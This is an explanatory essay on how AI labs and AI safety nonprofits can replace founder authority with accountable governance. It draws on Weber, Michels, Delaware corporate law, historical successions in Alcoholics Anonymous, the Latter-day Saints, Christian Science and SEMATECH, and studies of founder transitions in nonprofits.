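# How AI labs and AI safety nonprofits move from founder authority to accountable governance

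## What founder authority is and how it turns into an office

Founder authority is power that people grant someone because of who they are and what they have done, beyond any post they hold. Many AI labs and AI safety nonprofits began with it, as staff, donors and investors joined because they trusted the few people who started the organisation. These organisations decide which AI systems to train, how to test them and whether to release them. If the systems become as powerful as founders often predict, those decisions will affect many people who never chose the founders and cannot remove them. Founders also die, fall out with each other and change their minds. It therefore matters whether an organisation can correct or replace its founder without falling apart. An organisation has accountable governance when someone other than the leader can get the facts, judge the leader's conduct and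 enforce consequences.

### Weber's three types of authority

The usual vocabulary for this subject comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English translation of part of his *Economy and Society*, he asked why people obey. He thought that habit, affection and self-interest all play a part, but that a system of authority resting on them alone would be unreliable. People also have to believe that whoever gives the orders has a right to give them. Weber sorted systems of authority by the kind of right that people believe in.

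Under legal authority, people obey rules. They obey a person only because the rules put that person in an office, and only within the powers of that office. The officeholder keeps written records and owns neither the budget nor the position. Under traditional authority, people obey a chief who holds the position by custom, and custom also limits what the chief may demand. Under charismatic authority, people obey an individual because they believe that person has exceptional gifts.

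Weber took the word "charisma", which means "gift of grace", from early Christianity. In his account, charisma depends on how followers regard the leader, not on whether the gift is real. His examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, though he allowed that Smith might have been a deliberate swindler.

Such a leader's followers have no careers or fixed posts. The leader calls them to the work, they live on gifts or plunder, and the leader settles their disputes case by case, without rules. The need to succeed is a crude check on the leader. Followers gradually stop believing if the leader fails for long, and above all if they gain nothing from being led. In China, a drought, a flood or a lost war could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate.

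These are pure types, and Weber expected mixtures almost everywhere. He noted that even a lawful government will not survive if it fails strikingly and for long enough.

### Why charisma does not last

According to Weber, charismatic authority exists in its pure form only at the beginning. It then either vanishes or changes into lasting offices, rules, customs or inheritance. He called this change routinization and traced it mostly to the people around the leader. The followers want the community to continue. The staff want this even more, partly for the sake of the ideal and partly because they want families, secure positions and regular incomes. A few enthusiasts may live for the cause alone, but most people eventually have to make a living from it. So the staff turn tasks into paid posts and set tests for newcomers.

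The tests are a good sign of whether the leader or the staff has more power. A genuinely charismatic leader can refuse them and choose whomever he likes, but a successor chosen by the staff cannot. The need for regular income also weakens personal authority, because gifts and windfalls will not pay for a permanent administration.

All this comes to a head when the leader dies or leaves. Weber listed six ways in which a group may settle the succession:

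1. The group searches for a person who bears certain signs. Tibetan Buddhists find a new Dalai Lama by looking for a child whose traits they take as proof of reincarnation.
2. It relies on revelation, for instance an oracle or the drawing of lots. By tradition a war oracle chose Saul, the king of Israel.
3. The leader designates a successor. The Romans appointed their dictators in this way.
4. The leader's staff designate one, and the community recognises the choice. The clergy originally chose bishops, the pope among them, and the laity acknowledged them.
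5. The gift passes by blood. Under the Indian caste system, birth qualified people for positions from ruler down to village barber.
6. The gift attaches to an office, and a ritual passes it on. A priest acquires it through anointing or the laying on of hands.

Each of these changes the source of the leader's right to lead, and some make the leader harder to challenge. A priest's office, for example, lends sanctity to what he does, whatever his moral character, as the sociologist William Swatos notes in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*. This protects bad bishops as well as helping the church survive them.

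Designation by the staff began as a duty to find the one right person, rather than as a vote. The minority might be correct, and a wrong choice was an offence that called for atonement. Over time people came to see the procedure as an election. The followers' recognition, which they had once owed to the true leader, became the source of the leader's right to lead, so they could also depose him. Of all the paths Weber described, this comes nearest to accountability, but he was wary of it. A leader who asks devoted followers to confirm him in a plebiscite, as both Napoleons did, appears to submit to their will but is actually drawing on their devotion.

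### Routine without accountability

Routinization can therefore produce an organisation full of offices and rules in which nobody can hold the leader to account. Inheritance is the clearest case. Once a group accepts that authority runs in a family, the heir rules by right, without needing his followers' recognition, and he may have no gifts. A founder had to keep succeeding to keep authority, which was the only check on charismatic rule, and inheritance removes that check without replacing it.

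Robert Michels, another German-born sociologist, reached a similarly bleak conclusion about organisations that believed in democracy. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, the world's first socialist party with a million members, to which he had belonged. In *Oligarchy*, a selection from his book *Political Parties*, Michels argues that thousands of members cannot run a party by meeting and talking, so they choose delegates. As the work grows complicated, the delegates become full-time specialists, who are hard to replace because they know things the members do not. The members can still dismiss them but seldom dare, because the party would lose its experienced leaders and its public standing. Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and this became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

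Michels paid particular attention to the threat to resign, which looks like deference but in his view usually works as a show of indispensability. In 1864 a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed a change to its rules. The president, Ferdinand Lassalle, was furious and told the association to protect him from such friction or find another president. It expelled the critic. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned over a disagreement with their own rank and file, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

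It seems safest to treat Michels's iron law of oligarchy as a strong tendency. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that professional functionaries tend to gain control of large parties, but is more skeptical of his broader claim. Michels himself conceded that members who need leaders can still replace one with another, generally when a rival appears. He also blamed the weakness of the rank and file partly on poverty and poor schooling, and thought that better-off people kept their leaders under closer control. This should weaken the tendency somewhat in an AI lab, where staff are well educated and competitors are eager to hire them. But any AI founder whom staff and investors think they cannot replace can still make Lassalle's threat.

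### Where the Weberian picture fits badly

The most obvious difference between AI founders and Weber's prophets and war heroes is money. Weber wrote that pure charisma is foreign to economic considerations, but employees of an AI company commonly hold shares in it. Employees who rally around a founder may believe in him, or they may expect the shares to fall without him, and outsiders will find it difficult to tell which. Weber also observed that a staff supports its chief most firmly when both its standing and its income depend on the chief keeping his position, and equity creates that dependence.

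Technical skill is also a source of founder authority. In Weber's account, a charismatic leader's staff had no technical training. He associated expertise with bureaucracy, which he described as control on the basis of knowledge. Researchers at a lab may follow a founder because the founder understands the research or is good at spotting people who do. Colleagues can check this authority against results, which they cannot do with a claim to revelation. But it also puts outside directors at a disadvantage, because they have to oversee someone who knows far more about the work.

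An AI company has a charter, a board and a payroll from early on, so its founder has legal as well as personal authority, and the two grow together. But the founder's position may never fully become an office in Weber's sense, because Weber's official does not own his position. Weber thought a capitalist entrepreneur owns his as definitely as a monarch does, and a founder who holds most of the votes fits that description. AI safety nonprofits have no shares to hand out and often live on gifts from a few donors, so they look more like Weber's bands of disciples.

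### Formal and effective authority

Weber noticed that officials can control an organization without owning any of it. Aghion and Tirole (1997) later turned this into a theory in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders formally control a board, for example, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

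The model has two parties, say a board and a chief executive, who must choose among several projects. At first the projects all look alike, and some are so bad that it would be better to do nothing than to choose blindly. The board learns what each project is worth with probability *p* and the executive does so with probability *q*. Each can raise that probability by working harder, at a rising cost. If the board knows the facts, it picks its own favourite, which is worth *B* to it. If only the executive knows them, the board accepts his proposal, because his interests overlap somewhat with its own. His favourite project is worth *αB* to the board on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures the overlap. The board can therefore expect

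*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB* − the cost of informing itself.

The executive has effective authority with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, where *p* is the probability that the board properly understands a decision and *q* is the probability that the executive does. If a part-time board properly understands one decision in five and the executive nine in ten, his proposal settles the matter 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the time, although the board has the right to overrule him every time.

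A board can get more control by learning more, but the executive will then put less effort into his proposals. He gains less from working out a good one when the board more often knows enough to overrule him. Authority shifts back towards him when the board is overloaded or a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

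In this model, the board's decisions are always carried out. In practice, employees can refuse or quit and investors can withhold money, which made it so hard for OpenAI's board to carry through its dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. So effective authority requires compliance as well as knowledge. Weber remarked that a chief is stronger than any single member of the staff but weaker than all of them together, and the same is true of a board.

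### Boards, duties and control

Formal authority in a corporation belongs to its board of directors. Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, and under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* the board manages the business or directs those who do. The board or the bylaws determine how the company chooses its officers. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove directors, with or without cause.

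The same rules cover a nonprofit unless its charter provides otherwise, with members in place of stockholders. But a nonprofit has no owners, and many have no members apart from the directors, who then pick their own successors, so nobody inside the organisation has authority over the board. The introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* observes that a board of equals tends to produce one dominant member, and gives the British cabinet and its prime minister as the example. Directors may rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers, so a board that hears only from the chief executive can still be meeting its legal obligations.

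Those obligations are mostly fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. Directors of an ordinary company must seek long-term value for the stockholders, and may look after workers or the public only as a means to that end. Directors of a nonprofit owe their duty to the organisation and its stated purpose.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) lies in between. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The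 company must report on its mission to stockholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that.

A Delaware court applied these provisions to a change of control on July 29, 2026, in the first written decision on the point. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the case. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted a rescue that let two of its lenders raise their stake from about 25 per cent of the common stock to nearly 85 per cent. Other stockholders sued the independent directors who had approved it. The court held that PBC directors, unlike directors of an ordinary company, have no duty to pursue the best price available in a change of control. It dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs challenged only the financial side of the decision and accepted that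 the directors were disinterested. The PBC form therefore removes an argument that shareholders could otherwise use against directors, but it does not give anyone else the power to enforce the mission.

Shareholders generally owe one another no fiduciary duties. Controlling shareholders are the exception, and only in limited circumstances (Pollman and Will, 2025, *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control*). Faegre Drinker's *Avoiding Enhanced Scrutiny of Transactions Involving Controlling Stockholders* explains that a shareholder is controlling in Delaware if they hold most of the votes, have the right to elect most of the board, or hold at least a third of the votes and also run the business, and so have equivalent power. A controlling shareholder need not own much of the company. In the Delaware case *In re EZCORP Inc. Consulting Agreement Derivative Litigation*, one man controlled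 all of the votes through a class of shares that made up 5.5 per cent of the stock. Under the rule on removing directors, a founder who controls the votes may therefore dismiss a board that has dismissed them as chief executive.

### Five questions to ask of any organisation

Charters and titles reveal only part of this, so it helps to put the same questions to every organisation:

1. Who can remove the founder?
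2. Who chooses the successor?
3. Who can change the rules?
4. Who gets information independently of the founder?
5. Would staff and funders comply?

Suppose a researcher named Ruth starts a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It has twelve employees, and one donor supplies most of the budget. The board has five members: Ruth, her co-founder, her former doctoral supervisor, a lawyer and someone who works for the donor.

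Any three directors can remove Ruth, but the co-founder and the supervisor will back her, so the other two can't do it. The bylaws let the board choose her successor, but Ruth has told everyone that it will be the co-founder, and nobody has objected. Weber called this kind of succession designation by the leader. The board can amend the bylaws by majority vote, so Ruth and her two allies could add seats for their friends next week. The directors learn about the organisation from a quarterly report that Ruth writes. The donor gave the money because of Ruth, and nine of the twelve employees would follow her to a new organisation, so a board that dismissed her would keep only the lease, the website and three employees.

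Suppose Ruth agrees to replace her supervisor on the board with an independent director. Three directors could then vote against her, but the donor and the nine employees would still leave with her, and the board would still depend on her quarterly report. Two steps that require no change to the bylaws would make more difference. The donor could promise the organisation two years of funding whoever ran it, and the finance manager and senior researchers could report directly to the board.

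## How religious and social movements replaced their founders

Weber based his account of routinization largely on religious history, and most of the detailed cases still come from religions and reform movements. Their founders had no shares and few salaries to offer, so most followers stayed because they believed. This makes it easier to see when authority has moved from a person to something else than it is in a company.

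### One founder remembered, one forgotten

*Charisma and Its Routinization in Two Social Movement Organizations* (1986), by the American organisation researchers Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer, compares two nonprofits that dealt with alcoholism, and later research builds on it. According to Origins' *A Brief History of Alcoholics Anonymous*, Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) dates from 1935, when the New York stock speculator Bill Wilson met Bob Smith, a surgeon in Akron, Ohio. Both were alcoholics trying to stay sober. The National Council on Alcoholism came out of AA. Marty Mann, one of the first women to recover there, launched the council in 1944. *What Time Do You Want It To Be?* (Roizen, 2011) describes her as a publicist who made it a leading advocate of the idea that alcoholism is a disease.

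Trice and Beyer first needed a test for charisma that was stricter than "people admired her". They looked for five things: a person with extraordinary gifts, a crisis, a radical solution to it, followers who believed the person had a link to some higher power, and repeated successes that seemed to confirm the gifts. They judged that both Wilson and Mann had been charismatic leaders. They then asked what had become of that charisma, and concluded that five elements of routinization explained the difference:

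1. An administration separate from the founder puts the mission into practice.
2. Rites and ceremonies spread the founder's charisma among the members.
3. Written and oral traditions carry the message.
4. Members go on identifying with the original mission.
5. The successor resembles the founder and is committed to the founder's mission.

AA had an office that could run without Wilson, and he had written his message into the Twelve Steps, a recovery programme that members still read aloud. Newcomers hear longtime members tell how they stopped drinking, much as Wilson told Smith. Mann left no comparable text or ceremony. She had no full biography by then, and people in the field seldom mentioned her.

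Awbrey (2008), in *Becoming Bureaucratic*, a dissertation on AA and Narcotics Anonymous, summarises the comparison as showing that Mann's Council built an effective administration that could not sustain the force of her personal authority. So an organisation can be well run and still lose the authority its founder gave it.

Routinization may explain less of the contrast than Trice and Beyer thought. AA's treatment consists largely of people meeting and telling stories, so the founder's story survives as part of the treatment. The Council was an advocacy body that sought to persuade the public, and it had far less occasion for ceremony. The idea it promoted also spread well beyond the Council, and people rarely credit anyone for an idea they take for granted.

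A bigger problem for accountability is that Trice and Beyer counted routinization as a success if the founder's charisma outlasted the founder, and a dynasty could meet that standard. An organisation that has half forgotten its founder may well be easier to govern than one that treats the founder's sayings as scripture.

### Alcoholics Anonymous hands over while its founder is alive

AA is still the most instructive case, because Wilson spent years trying to make himself dispensable. From 1938, the Alcoholic Foundation managed AA's money, office and publications. Eight of its fifteen trustees were not alcoholics. Alcoholics Anonymous' *The 67th Annual General Service Conference* notes that the foundation had little connection to the groups except through Wilson and Smith. Members had no say over the trustees, who relied on the two founders for guidance.

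AA's first step was to write down limits on what anyone in it could do. Wilson drafted the Twelve Traditions in the 1940s, and members adopted them at a convention in 1950. Under the version in AA Australia's *AAs Traditional Legacy Documents* (2025), each group answers only to its own conscience but should consult the trustees before doing anything that might greatly affect AA as a whole. Under another Tradition, leaders are trusted servants who do not govern. The Traditions limited the centre's power over the groups but did not settle who would control the centre once the founders had gone.

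AA cofounder Bob Smith fell seriously ill in 1947. His cofounder, Bill Wilson, wanted the trustees to answer to an elected conference, and they resisted. AA Australia's *Two-Thirds Majority Delegates at Conference*, by an Australian trustee, describes the dispute. At one point Wilson reminded the board that the law-school textbook on trusts had been mostly "a long and melancholy account" of trustees' misconduct, but this did not win them over. Bernard Smith, the board's nonalcoholic chairman, eventually persuaded the others. The General Service Conference first met in April 1951, on a trial basis. Its draft charter let the delegates give the trustees direct orders by a two-thirds vote. In 1954 the Alcoholic Foundation became the General Service Board, which AA Grapevine's *4th General Service Conf of AA* (1954), a report in AA's own magazine, called "simply the custodial arm" of the Conference.

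The handover took place in St. Louis in July 1955, when Wilson proposed a resolution to a crowd of several thousand making the Conference the "sole successors" to the founders. The crowd shouted its approval. This resembled the plebiscite that Weber distrusted, except that the followers were confirming the leader's decision to give up authority. According to AA Grapevine's *AA's Co-founder Asks Fellowship to "Take Over"* (1955), the resolution also barred the Conference from changing the Traditions on its own. To change them, it must notify the registered groups of the world, allow at least six months, and obtain written consent from three-quarters of the groups that reply. The Conference also may not make rules binding on any group.

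Wilson then began to lose votes. He had long wanted alcoholics to hold a majority of the trusteeships. In 1962 the board advised against the change by 10 votes to 4, and the Conference kept the nonalcoholic majority by 72 to 36 (AA Grapevine, *Conference Report*, 1962). The organisation did not split over the decision.

In 1965 the board's chairman, John Norris, a physician and not an alcoholic, proposed a new plan to the Conference. It would change the board from ten nonalcoholic and nine alcoholic trustees to seven nonalcoholic and fourteen alcoholic ones. He argued in AA Grapevine's *About the new Trustees' Program* (1966) that nobody in the movement had been sober for more than three years when AA first set up the board, whereas the latest delegates averaged eleven years. The trustees now backed the plan by 16 to 1. Norris wrote in *Trustees Program for Structuring the General Service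 Board* (1966) that the reversal came about because some opponents' terms had expired, tempers had cooled, and the nonalcoholic trustees had drafted the outline themselves. No sitting trustee would lose a seat, since the numbers would change only as people retired or died. After a year to consider the plan, the delegates approved it in 1966. By 1986 the board had fourteen alcoholic trustees and six nonalcoholic ones, according to AA Grapevine's *Around AA* (1986).

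AA's central rule, that a two-thirds vote of the Conference binds the board, has little legal force. The charter makes such a vote binding only "as a matter of tradition". The trustees legally control the corporation, but they defer to the Conference because the groups expect it and pay for the services. The rule has also had little testing. Wilson remarked that no issue had ever divided the delegates from the other voting members.

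In Australia, softer wording weakened such a rule without anyone seizing power. The American design required area delegates to make up at least two-thirds of the Conference, so that they could bind the board by themselves. The Australian service manual said that they "should ideally" exceed two-thirds. By the Australian trustee's count, there are 22 possible delegate seats, and 30 would be needed if every other voting position were filled. That implies 15 other voters, so the delegates could hold at most about 59 per cent of the votes, too few to instruct the board by themselves. Members have raised the matter since 1982, and AA Australia's *Ratio of Delegate to non-delegate Conference Members* (2024) lists ten earlier years in which it came up.

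Some scholars have gone further and credited AA with breaking Michels's iron law of oligarchy. Awbrey thinks they took the Traditions at face value and studied local meetings when they should have studied the headquarters. He divides AA's history into a charismatic stage up to 1949, a patriarchal stage from 1950 until Wilson's death in 1971, and a bureaucratic stage after that. His correction seems fair. By his dating, Wilson was still a father figure for sixteen years after he formally handed over. But the 1962 votes suggest that a father figure can be overruled, and a bureaucratic organisation can still have delegates who elect and instruct its leaders.

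### The Latter-day Saints turn a quarrel into a queue

Joseph Smith left the Mormons no single plan for his succession, and several people could claim that he had intended them to lead. On June 27, 1844, a mob killed him in a jail in Carthage, Illinois, along with his brother Hyrum, the most obvious successor. Sidney Rigdon, the surviving counsellor in the church's highest body, the First Presidency, offered to act as the church's guardian. Brigham Young led the Twelve Apostles, to whom Smith had given charge of much church business. James Strang, a recent convert, produced a letter in which Smith appeared to appoint him. Smith had also blessed his eldest son, then eleven, in terms that some members took as a promise that the boy would succeed him. There was therefore a living candidate for several of the routes to succession that Weber described.

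On August 8 a large meeting at Nauvoo, the Mormon city in Illinois, heard Rigdon and Young and voted to uphold the Twelve, which moved authority from one man to a group. Young asked the crowd to let the Twelve carry on, not to accept a second prophet immediately. The Twelve were already running missions and handling church affairs, so the vote formally backed people who had much of the effective authority.

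But it bound only those who accepted it. The church expelled Rigdon within weeks, and he started his own. Strang gathered a following and had himself crowned king on an island in Lake Michigan. In 1860 Smith's son took charge of a separate church, now called the Community of Christ, and his family supplied its presidents until 1996.

The Latter-day Saints took about half a century after Joseph Smith's death to make succession by office routine. Brigham Young became president in December 1847, three and a half years after Smith died. After Young's death in 1877, the apostles led collectively for three years before John Taylor became president, and they led for nearly two more years after Taylor died. In 1898, Lorenzo Snow became president eleven days after his predecessor's death. Since then, the senior apostle has become president within weeks of each president's death, most recently when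 Dallin H. Oaks succeeded Russell M. Nelson in October 2025.

Succession by seniority still requires someone to define seniority. In 1875 Young shaped the succession while he was still leader by ruling that seniority counted from the start of unbroken service. This put Taylor ahead of two men who had become apostles before him but had fallen out with the church for a time.

Succession by seniority has worked very well at preventing disputes like the one that followed Joseph Smith's death in 1844, because rivals have nothing to contest. But nobody judges whether the next president of the LDS Church is fit for the job, and he holds it for life. Ezra Taft Benson remained president until he died in 1994, although illness had kept him out of public duties for years. Smith's scriptures provide for a council that can try a president for misconduct, but no president has lost office that way.

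### Christian Science and the consent of a dead founder

Mary Baker Eddy, who founded Christian Science, governed her church through written by-laws. Her *Manual of the Mother Church* (1908) forbade anyone to adopt, amend or annul a by-law without her written consent. The church's directors in Boston could fill a vacancy on their board only with a candidate she approved. These provisions kept her in control while she lived but included no arrangement for replacing her consent after she died on December 3, 1910.

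Her followers could read the text in two ways. If a requirement lapses once nobody can meet it, the directors could go on appointing one another without her. If it still stands, her death ended their power to fill vacancies, and the central organisation should have dwindled, leaving local churches to govern themselves. The directors took the first view and stayed in charge, but left the by-laws unchanged. Some Christian Scientists still argue for the second.

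Eddy had also created two bodies that each drew authority directly from her. One deed of trust set up the directors, and another, dated January 25, 1898, gave the church's publishing business to three trustees. While she lived, she could settle any dispute between them. In 1919 the directors tried to remove one of the publishing trustees, and the trustees sued.

The dispute was over a phrase in Eddy's deed, which gave the power to declare a trusteeship vacant to the directors together with the "First Members", a group she later stripped of its powers and abolished. A court-appointed master found for the trustees, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled against them in *Eustace v. Dickey* (1921). The newspaper report *Dismisses Suit Brought Against Church Directorate* says the court held that the directors could remove a trustee and dismissed the suit. While the case was pending,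 many church members cancelled their subscriptions to the trustees' publications out of loyalty to the directors.

In *Attorney General v. Eustace* (1921), the Massachusetts attorney general asked the state's Supreme Judicial Court to declare the church a public charitable trust. Some members brought their own suit in the same court, *Krauthoff v. Attorney General*, and lost, partly because they had no private interest at stake and the attorney general already represented the public interest. Members of American charities often face the same obstacle when they think their leaders have strayed.

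The result was a board that appoints its own members under by-laws that nobody can amend. Eddy presumably meant the consent rule to protect her teaching from her successors, but it also prevented church members from adding elections or term limits that would have checked her successors' power.

### SEMATECH after Robert Noyce

Unlike these movements, SEMATECH had to build something technically difficult. Fourteen American chip makers formed this research consortium in 1987 because they feared losing the industry to Japan, and the federal government paid about half the cost. Its first chief executive was Robert Noyce, co-inventor of the integrated circuit and co-founder of Intel. He ran it for the last two years of his life (Berlin, *Entrepreneurship and the Rise of Silicon Valley*) and died suddenly in June 1990.

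In *Transforming an industry in crisis*, Beyer and Browning (1999) examined what happened to Noyce's influence, using two sets of in-depth interviews with people at various levels, archives, on-site observation, informal conversations and a key informant. They found that his vision persisted after his death through routines that he and his colleagues had set up earlier, and that SEMATECH had an unusually participative and democratic culture. This fits Trice and Beyer's theory. Noyce had no chance to arrange a farewell like Wilson's, so whatever was going to carry on without him had to be in place before he died.

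Beyer and Browning also describe how other industry leaders deliberately supported Noyce's charisma. Many had known one another since the early days of chip-making, and they presented the industry's situation as a fight for survival against an unprincipled adversary. Noyce's authority therefore came partly from his peers, who built it up because the consortium needed a figurehead. People who build up a leader this way can presumably do the same for a successor.

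SEMATECH's control structure probably mattered at least as much as its culture. Noyce did not own it. The member companies had hired him and could have replaced him. They funded SEMATECH along with the government and sent their own engineers to work there, so they could find out how things were going without asking him. When he died, SEMATECH lost a respected leader, but control did not change hands. Its smooth succession is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a founder who holds most of a lab's votes, or who picked its directors, leaves or dies.

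The consortium also outgrew its purpose. *Terminating Institutionalized Termination* (2011) uses it as a case of a temporary project that became a permanent organisation. Weber would have expected this, because people's jobs depended on the consortium.

### Few cases, and mostly survivors

Histories tend to cover movements that lasted, but the Washingtonians, a forerunner of AA, did not. Six drinking companions started the group in Baltimore in 1840. Like AA, they held weekly meetings where drinkers told their stories and helped one another. *A Narrative Timeline of AA History* (Arthur S., 2014) reports that the Washingtonians claimed 200,000 members within about a year and were fading by 1847. They declined because they had let in so many temperance campaigners that the group turned from reforming drunkards to campaigning for prohibition, not because a founder died or successors fought over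 control. Arthur S. reads this as showing the value of AA's Traditions, as an AA member might, but it also suggests that a movement can solve the problem of replacing its founders, or never face it, and still collapse.

The evidence for the theory is thin. Trice and Beyer used five elements to explain what happened in two organisations, so nobody can tell which elements mattered. One of them, continued identification with the founder's mission, comes close to restating the outcome. Another, a successor who resembles the founder, doesn't fit AA well, because the successor there was a conference. Beyer also co-wrote the SEMATECH study that confirmed the theory. A later dissertation, *How is charisma routinized?*, simulated the five elements on a computer but took its data from the SEMATECH study, so it shows that the theory can be turned into a working simulation but adds no new case. It quotes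 the leadership scholars Conger and Kanungo, who wrote in 1998, "We know almost nothing about the routinization of charismatic leadership."

The word "charisma" also covers several different qualities. Followers of Joseph Smith and Eddy believed that God had chosen their leader to reveal the truth. Mann was a gifted campaigner, and Noyce was an admired engineer with a famous career. Losing a prophet may differ from losing an admired chief executive, and lessons from the first may exaggerate the effects of the second.

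### What to expect when the founder wrote the rules

With those cautions, the cases give some grounds for prediction. If an organisation's rules require the founder's approval for appointments or amendments but don't cover the founder's death, incapacity or departure, the people running it day to day will probably interpret the rules in their own favour and stay in charge, and the rules will probably become harder to change. This outcome is more likely than paralysis or democracy. A drafter can easily check for this problem by reading each clause as if the founder had just died.

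Two bodies that each get their powers directly from the founder will probably coexist while the founder can settle their disputes. After that, they are likely to fight over who can remove whom, and a judge who knows little about the mission will decide. In Boston, the fight began about eight years later. Trust agreements designed to outlive a company's founders run the same risk, especially if they refer to a group that may later cease to exist.

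A founder's promise to hand over control is weak evidence that they will do so until they have lost an important vote and accepted the result. Wilson lost such a vote in 1962 and lived to see his proposal pass by ordinary means a few years later. His is only one case, and he was unusually willing to hand over control. Still, if a founder has never been outvoted, nobody can be sure that the organisation's rules will hold against the founder. Formulas such as "two-thirds of delegates" or "the longest-serving member" also need watching, because a small change in the definition can move control without anyone voting to move it.

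Prophets' followers could leave and start again with little more than their belief. Staff who leave an AI lab can take their knowledge, but the company keeps the models, computers and contracts. A succession fight at a lab should therefore resemble the one in Boston more than the one in Nauvoo. The two sides would argue in court over who controls the property, while employees and customers put pressure on one side or the other, as subscribers to Eddy's publications did.

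## What studies find when founders hand over organisations

Most founders who give up control run charities or start-ups, and there are enough of them for researchers to measure how often they leave, whether they stay on in another role and how the organisation fares afterwards. Researchers have rarely measured whether a board could overrule a founder who stayed. The evidence is therefore better on whether organisations survive a succession than on whether anyone can hold the leader to account after it.

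### Founder's syndrome

Founder's syndrome is the nonprofit sector's name for an organisation's harmful dependence on its founder. Block and Rosenberg (2002), in *Toward an Understanding of Founder's Syndrome*, tried to measure it by asking Colorado nonprofits about their boards and comparing founder-led organisations with the rest. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Rediagnosing Founder's Syndrome* (2013) reports that 31 per cent of the founder-led organisations in their study had term limits for directors, against 49 per cent of the others, and 80 per cent had boards that met at least quarterly, against 87 per cent. Respondents in founder-led organisations were also more likely to name the executive director as the most influential person at a board meeting.

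Block and Rosenberg concluded that there was "considerable truth" in some of the stories about founders. Nonprofit Quarterly's article calls the results inconclusive, because founder-led boards did better on other measures. They were more likely to have reviewed the mission in the past year, to have full attendance and to send out agendas ahead of time. The founder-led organisations also had smaller budgets, and small organisations may have fewer formal rules regardless of who leads them. The gap in term limits still matters, because without them the friends a founder first recruited can stay on the board indefinitely.

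The article's other criticism is that the label blames founders for failings that any leader can have. Lawrence Small, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in the 2000s, was by most accounts imperious from the day he arrived, and he was neither a founder nor a long-serving chief. Fernsler (2021), in *When Founder's Syndrome Is Used for Personal Gain*, describes a nonprofit director who had not founded his organisation but had a founder's authority. The board left him unchecked because the organisation had grown so well under him. When the board discovered his affair with a subordinate, it asked him to resign, then let him name his successor. He named the subordinate, and the board agreed.

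Recent work also puts much of the responsibility on boards. Kislenko and Barr (2025), in *Avoiding founder's syndrome through good governance*, interviewed founders and board chairs of Canadian nonprofits and concluded that a strong, engaged board is one of the best protections against the syndrome. Barr told Carleton University that some founders deliberately keep directors from learning what a board should do, and that some chairs are afraid to discuss succession with 80-year-old founders. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Strong Boards an Antidote to Founder Syndrome* traces the problem to how boards are formed, usually from people the founder picked. These are observations by people who advise boards, with no comparison group, but they are plausible. They imply that an organisation can start to address the problem while the founder is still in charge.

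### The case for keeping the founder around

*Making Founder Successions Work* (Tuomala, Yeh and Milway, 2018) challenged the standard advice that a departing founder should make a clean break. The study was for the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy that works with nonprofits. The researchers randomly sampled 2,000 American nonprofits from a database of tax filings and found 106 whose founder had handed over between 2009 and 2015. All had started after 1975 and had revenue above $3 million. A separate survey of board members and nonprofit leaders covered 202 founder transitions, and the researchers interviewed 49 people at 31 organisations.

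In the survey, 24 per cent of founders had left involuntarily and 31 per cent had made an amicable clean break. The other 45 per cent had stayed in some capacity, about half of them in a significant role on the staff or board and half in a lighter one, such as adviser. The best results came when the founder stayed and an insider took over:

| Outcome | Founder stayed, insider succeeded | All other founder transitions |
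|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew faster than in a control group | 47% | 39% |
| Successor lasted more than three years | 73% | 65% |
| Organisation rated the transition a success | 88% | 69% |

The right-hand column combines clean breaks with cases where the founder stayed on under an outsider or was forced out by the board. Tuomala and colleagues found that forced departures were the least likely to succeed, often because the board had waited until the situation was critical. The table therefore cannot separate the benefit of keeping the founder from the benefit of promoting an insider or of avoiding a crisis.

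The revenue and tenure gaps, both 8 percentage points, are also small for a sample of this size. They seem to rest on the 106 cases from tax filings. Even if those cases split evenly between the columns, which would give the most precise comparison, each gap would have a standard error of about 9 or 10 points. The gap in self-rated success is too large to attribute to chance, but the people giving the ratings had often helped to choose the arrangement.

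A comparison that gets less attention gives better evidence. It covers organisations whose outgoing chief executive was not the founder but had served more than ten years. When that person stayed on in some role, 39 per cent of the organisations outgrew the control group, compared with 24 per cent when they left. The successor lasted more than three years in 80 per cent of the first group and 64 per cent of the second. These gaps are about twice as large, and the comparison is directly between staying and leaving.

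Even so, the organisations were not randomly assigned to these arrangements. Tuomala and colleagues advise keeping a founder only if the founder is able and willing to stay engaged, the board sees clear value in it, the founder wants the successor to succeed, and the successor is willing to work with the founder. An organisation that meets these conditions would probably also do well if the founder left entirely. Boards are also unlikely to offer a continuing role to a founder they have just fired for good reason.

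Failures could also be missing from the survey, because an organisation that collapsed after its founder left, or because the founder wouldn't leave, has nobody to answer it. The $3 million threshold excludes the small organisations that depend most heavily on one person, and Ruth's twelve-person nonprofit might well have fallen below it.

The measures also may not capture the kind of success that matters for accountability. A founder who keeps raising money will keep revenue up, but the organisation may depend on that founder as much as before. A successor may last three years because she is good at the job or because she never opposes the founder. The study gives good reason to doubt that a founder who stays will usually wreck the succession, but much weaker reason to think that staying causes success.

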